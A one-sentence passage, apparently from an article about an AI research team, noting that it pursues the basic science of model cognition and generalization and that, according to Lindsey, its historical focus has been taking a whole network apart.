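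The team still lists the basic science of model cognition and generalization among its current directions, but Lindsey describes the plan to take a whole network apart as what the team has historically focused on.
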